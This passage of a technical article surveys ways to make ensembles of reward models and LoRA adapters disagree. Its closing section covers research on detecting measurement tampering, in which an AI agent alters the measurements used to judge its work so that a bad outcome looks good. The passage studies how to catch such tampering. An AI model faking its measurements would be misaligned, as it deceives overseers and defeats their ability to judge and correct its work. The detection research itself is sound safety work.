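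They did not use a diversity penalty. A penalty applied only to the preference data would probably not solve the problem, because the good summaries in that data also tend to be long. The ensemble members would need long, bad summaries to disagree about, just as they need unlabelled images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds benchmark.

### Making adapters differ

Few developers can afford several pretraining runs, so many train an ensemble of low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices whose shared dimension is called the rank. The ensemble's members share nearly all their weights and differ from one another even less than fully fine-tuned copies do.

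Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attached adapters to a model that had finished five eighths of its training. Pairs of adapters had a quarter to a half of the spread of fully trained copies from the same point. By the formula above, those copies would have only about 30% of the spread of independently trained models, so the adapters would have roughly 8% to 15%. A larger rank improved each model, but even adapters with a rank of half the model's width had less than half the spread of the full copies. Adapters can look more diverse when they are compared with other fine-tuned models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a study that found good diversity in adapter ensembles for classification, but its baseline also shared a pretrained backbone.

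A penalty on adapter weights can make the adapters differ more. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that reward adapters with different random initializations gave poor uncertainty estimates, and attributed this to their similarity. Its method stacks the adapter matrices of all ensemble members into one matrix and rewards a large nuclear norm, the sum of that matrix's singular values. A second term limits the overall size of the weights.

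Suppose two adapters each consist of one row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the stacked matrix has singular values 1.41 and 0, which sum to 1.41. If the rows are perpendicular, the singular values are 1 and 1, which sum to 2, although the overall size of the weights is the same. The term therefore rewards adapters whose rows point in different directions. Like other penalties on weights, it does not guarantee that the members score real texts differently.

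More recent methods get variety from the data. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of language-model policies with adapters in the last layer and gives each example a random weight for each member, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Each member ignores about 37% of the examples and counts others two or more times. Tests without these weights showed that they were a key source of variety. Raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 also steadily increased the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the members' predicted probabilities differ. This added variety went with better performance, as ranks of 128 and 256 gave the best results on the task being optimised.

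*Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (2025) uses gradients to divide the training data. It trains one adapter on all the data, computes the loss gradient for each training instruction, groups instructions with similar gradients, and trains a separate adapter on each group. For a new instruction, it compares gradients again to set each adapter's weight. These groups are closer to the structured subsets that Yunis asks for, but they are based on how examples would change the model, and the method cannot separate a shortcut from a core feature.

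### Detecting faked measurements

The language-model experiment closest to the original purpose of diverse heads is a test of ACE, which makes two heads disagree on a chosen share of unlabelled examples. Daniels and colleagues applied it to measurement tampering, where an AI agent can hide a bad outcome by altering the several measurements used to judge it. A model has to tell real good outcomes from faked ones.

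The labelled training examples come from a trusted set in which the measurements are always accurate, so "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" are perfectly correlated. Daniels and colleagues also used an untrusted set, without labels, in which the two disagree in the roughly 10% of cases that are faked.

Choosing between the heads is unusually easy in tampering detection because the agent never tampers when the outcome is truly good. The two features can therefore differ only when the measurements are good and the outcome is bad. Daniels and colleagues trained the heads to disagree only in that pattern, with one head always answering "bad" on the disputed examples. That head is the detector, so identifying it requires no labelled examples.

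Two small language models were fine-tuned, CodeGen-350M on a benchmark called Diamond in a Vault and Pythia-1B on one called Generated Stories. Methods were scored by the area under the curve for separating real from faked good outcomes, averaged over eight random seeds. A probe for evidence of tampering scored highest on both, with 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE fell short of the probe but clearly beat the other methods designed for the benchmark. DivDis also beat those other methods on both datasets, but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

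The probe uses the separate measurements, which can reveal an agent that faked some but not all of them. ACE ignores this information, so it could still work against an agent that always fakes either all of them or none. But Daniels and colleagues set ACE's lower bound on disagreement to 0.1, the actual rate of faking, which a real user would have to guess. Scores on this benchmark also vary between implementations. The same probe had previously scored 0.86 on Generated Stories, ten points lower, and Daniels and colleagues suspect that differences in random starting weights and data order caused the gap.
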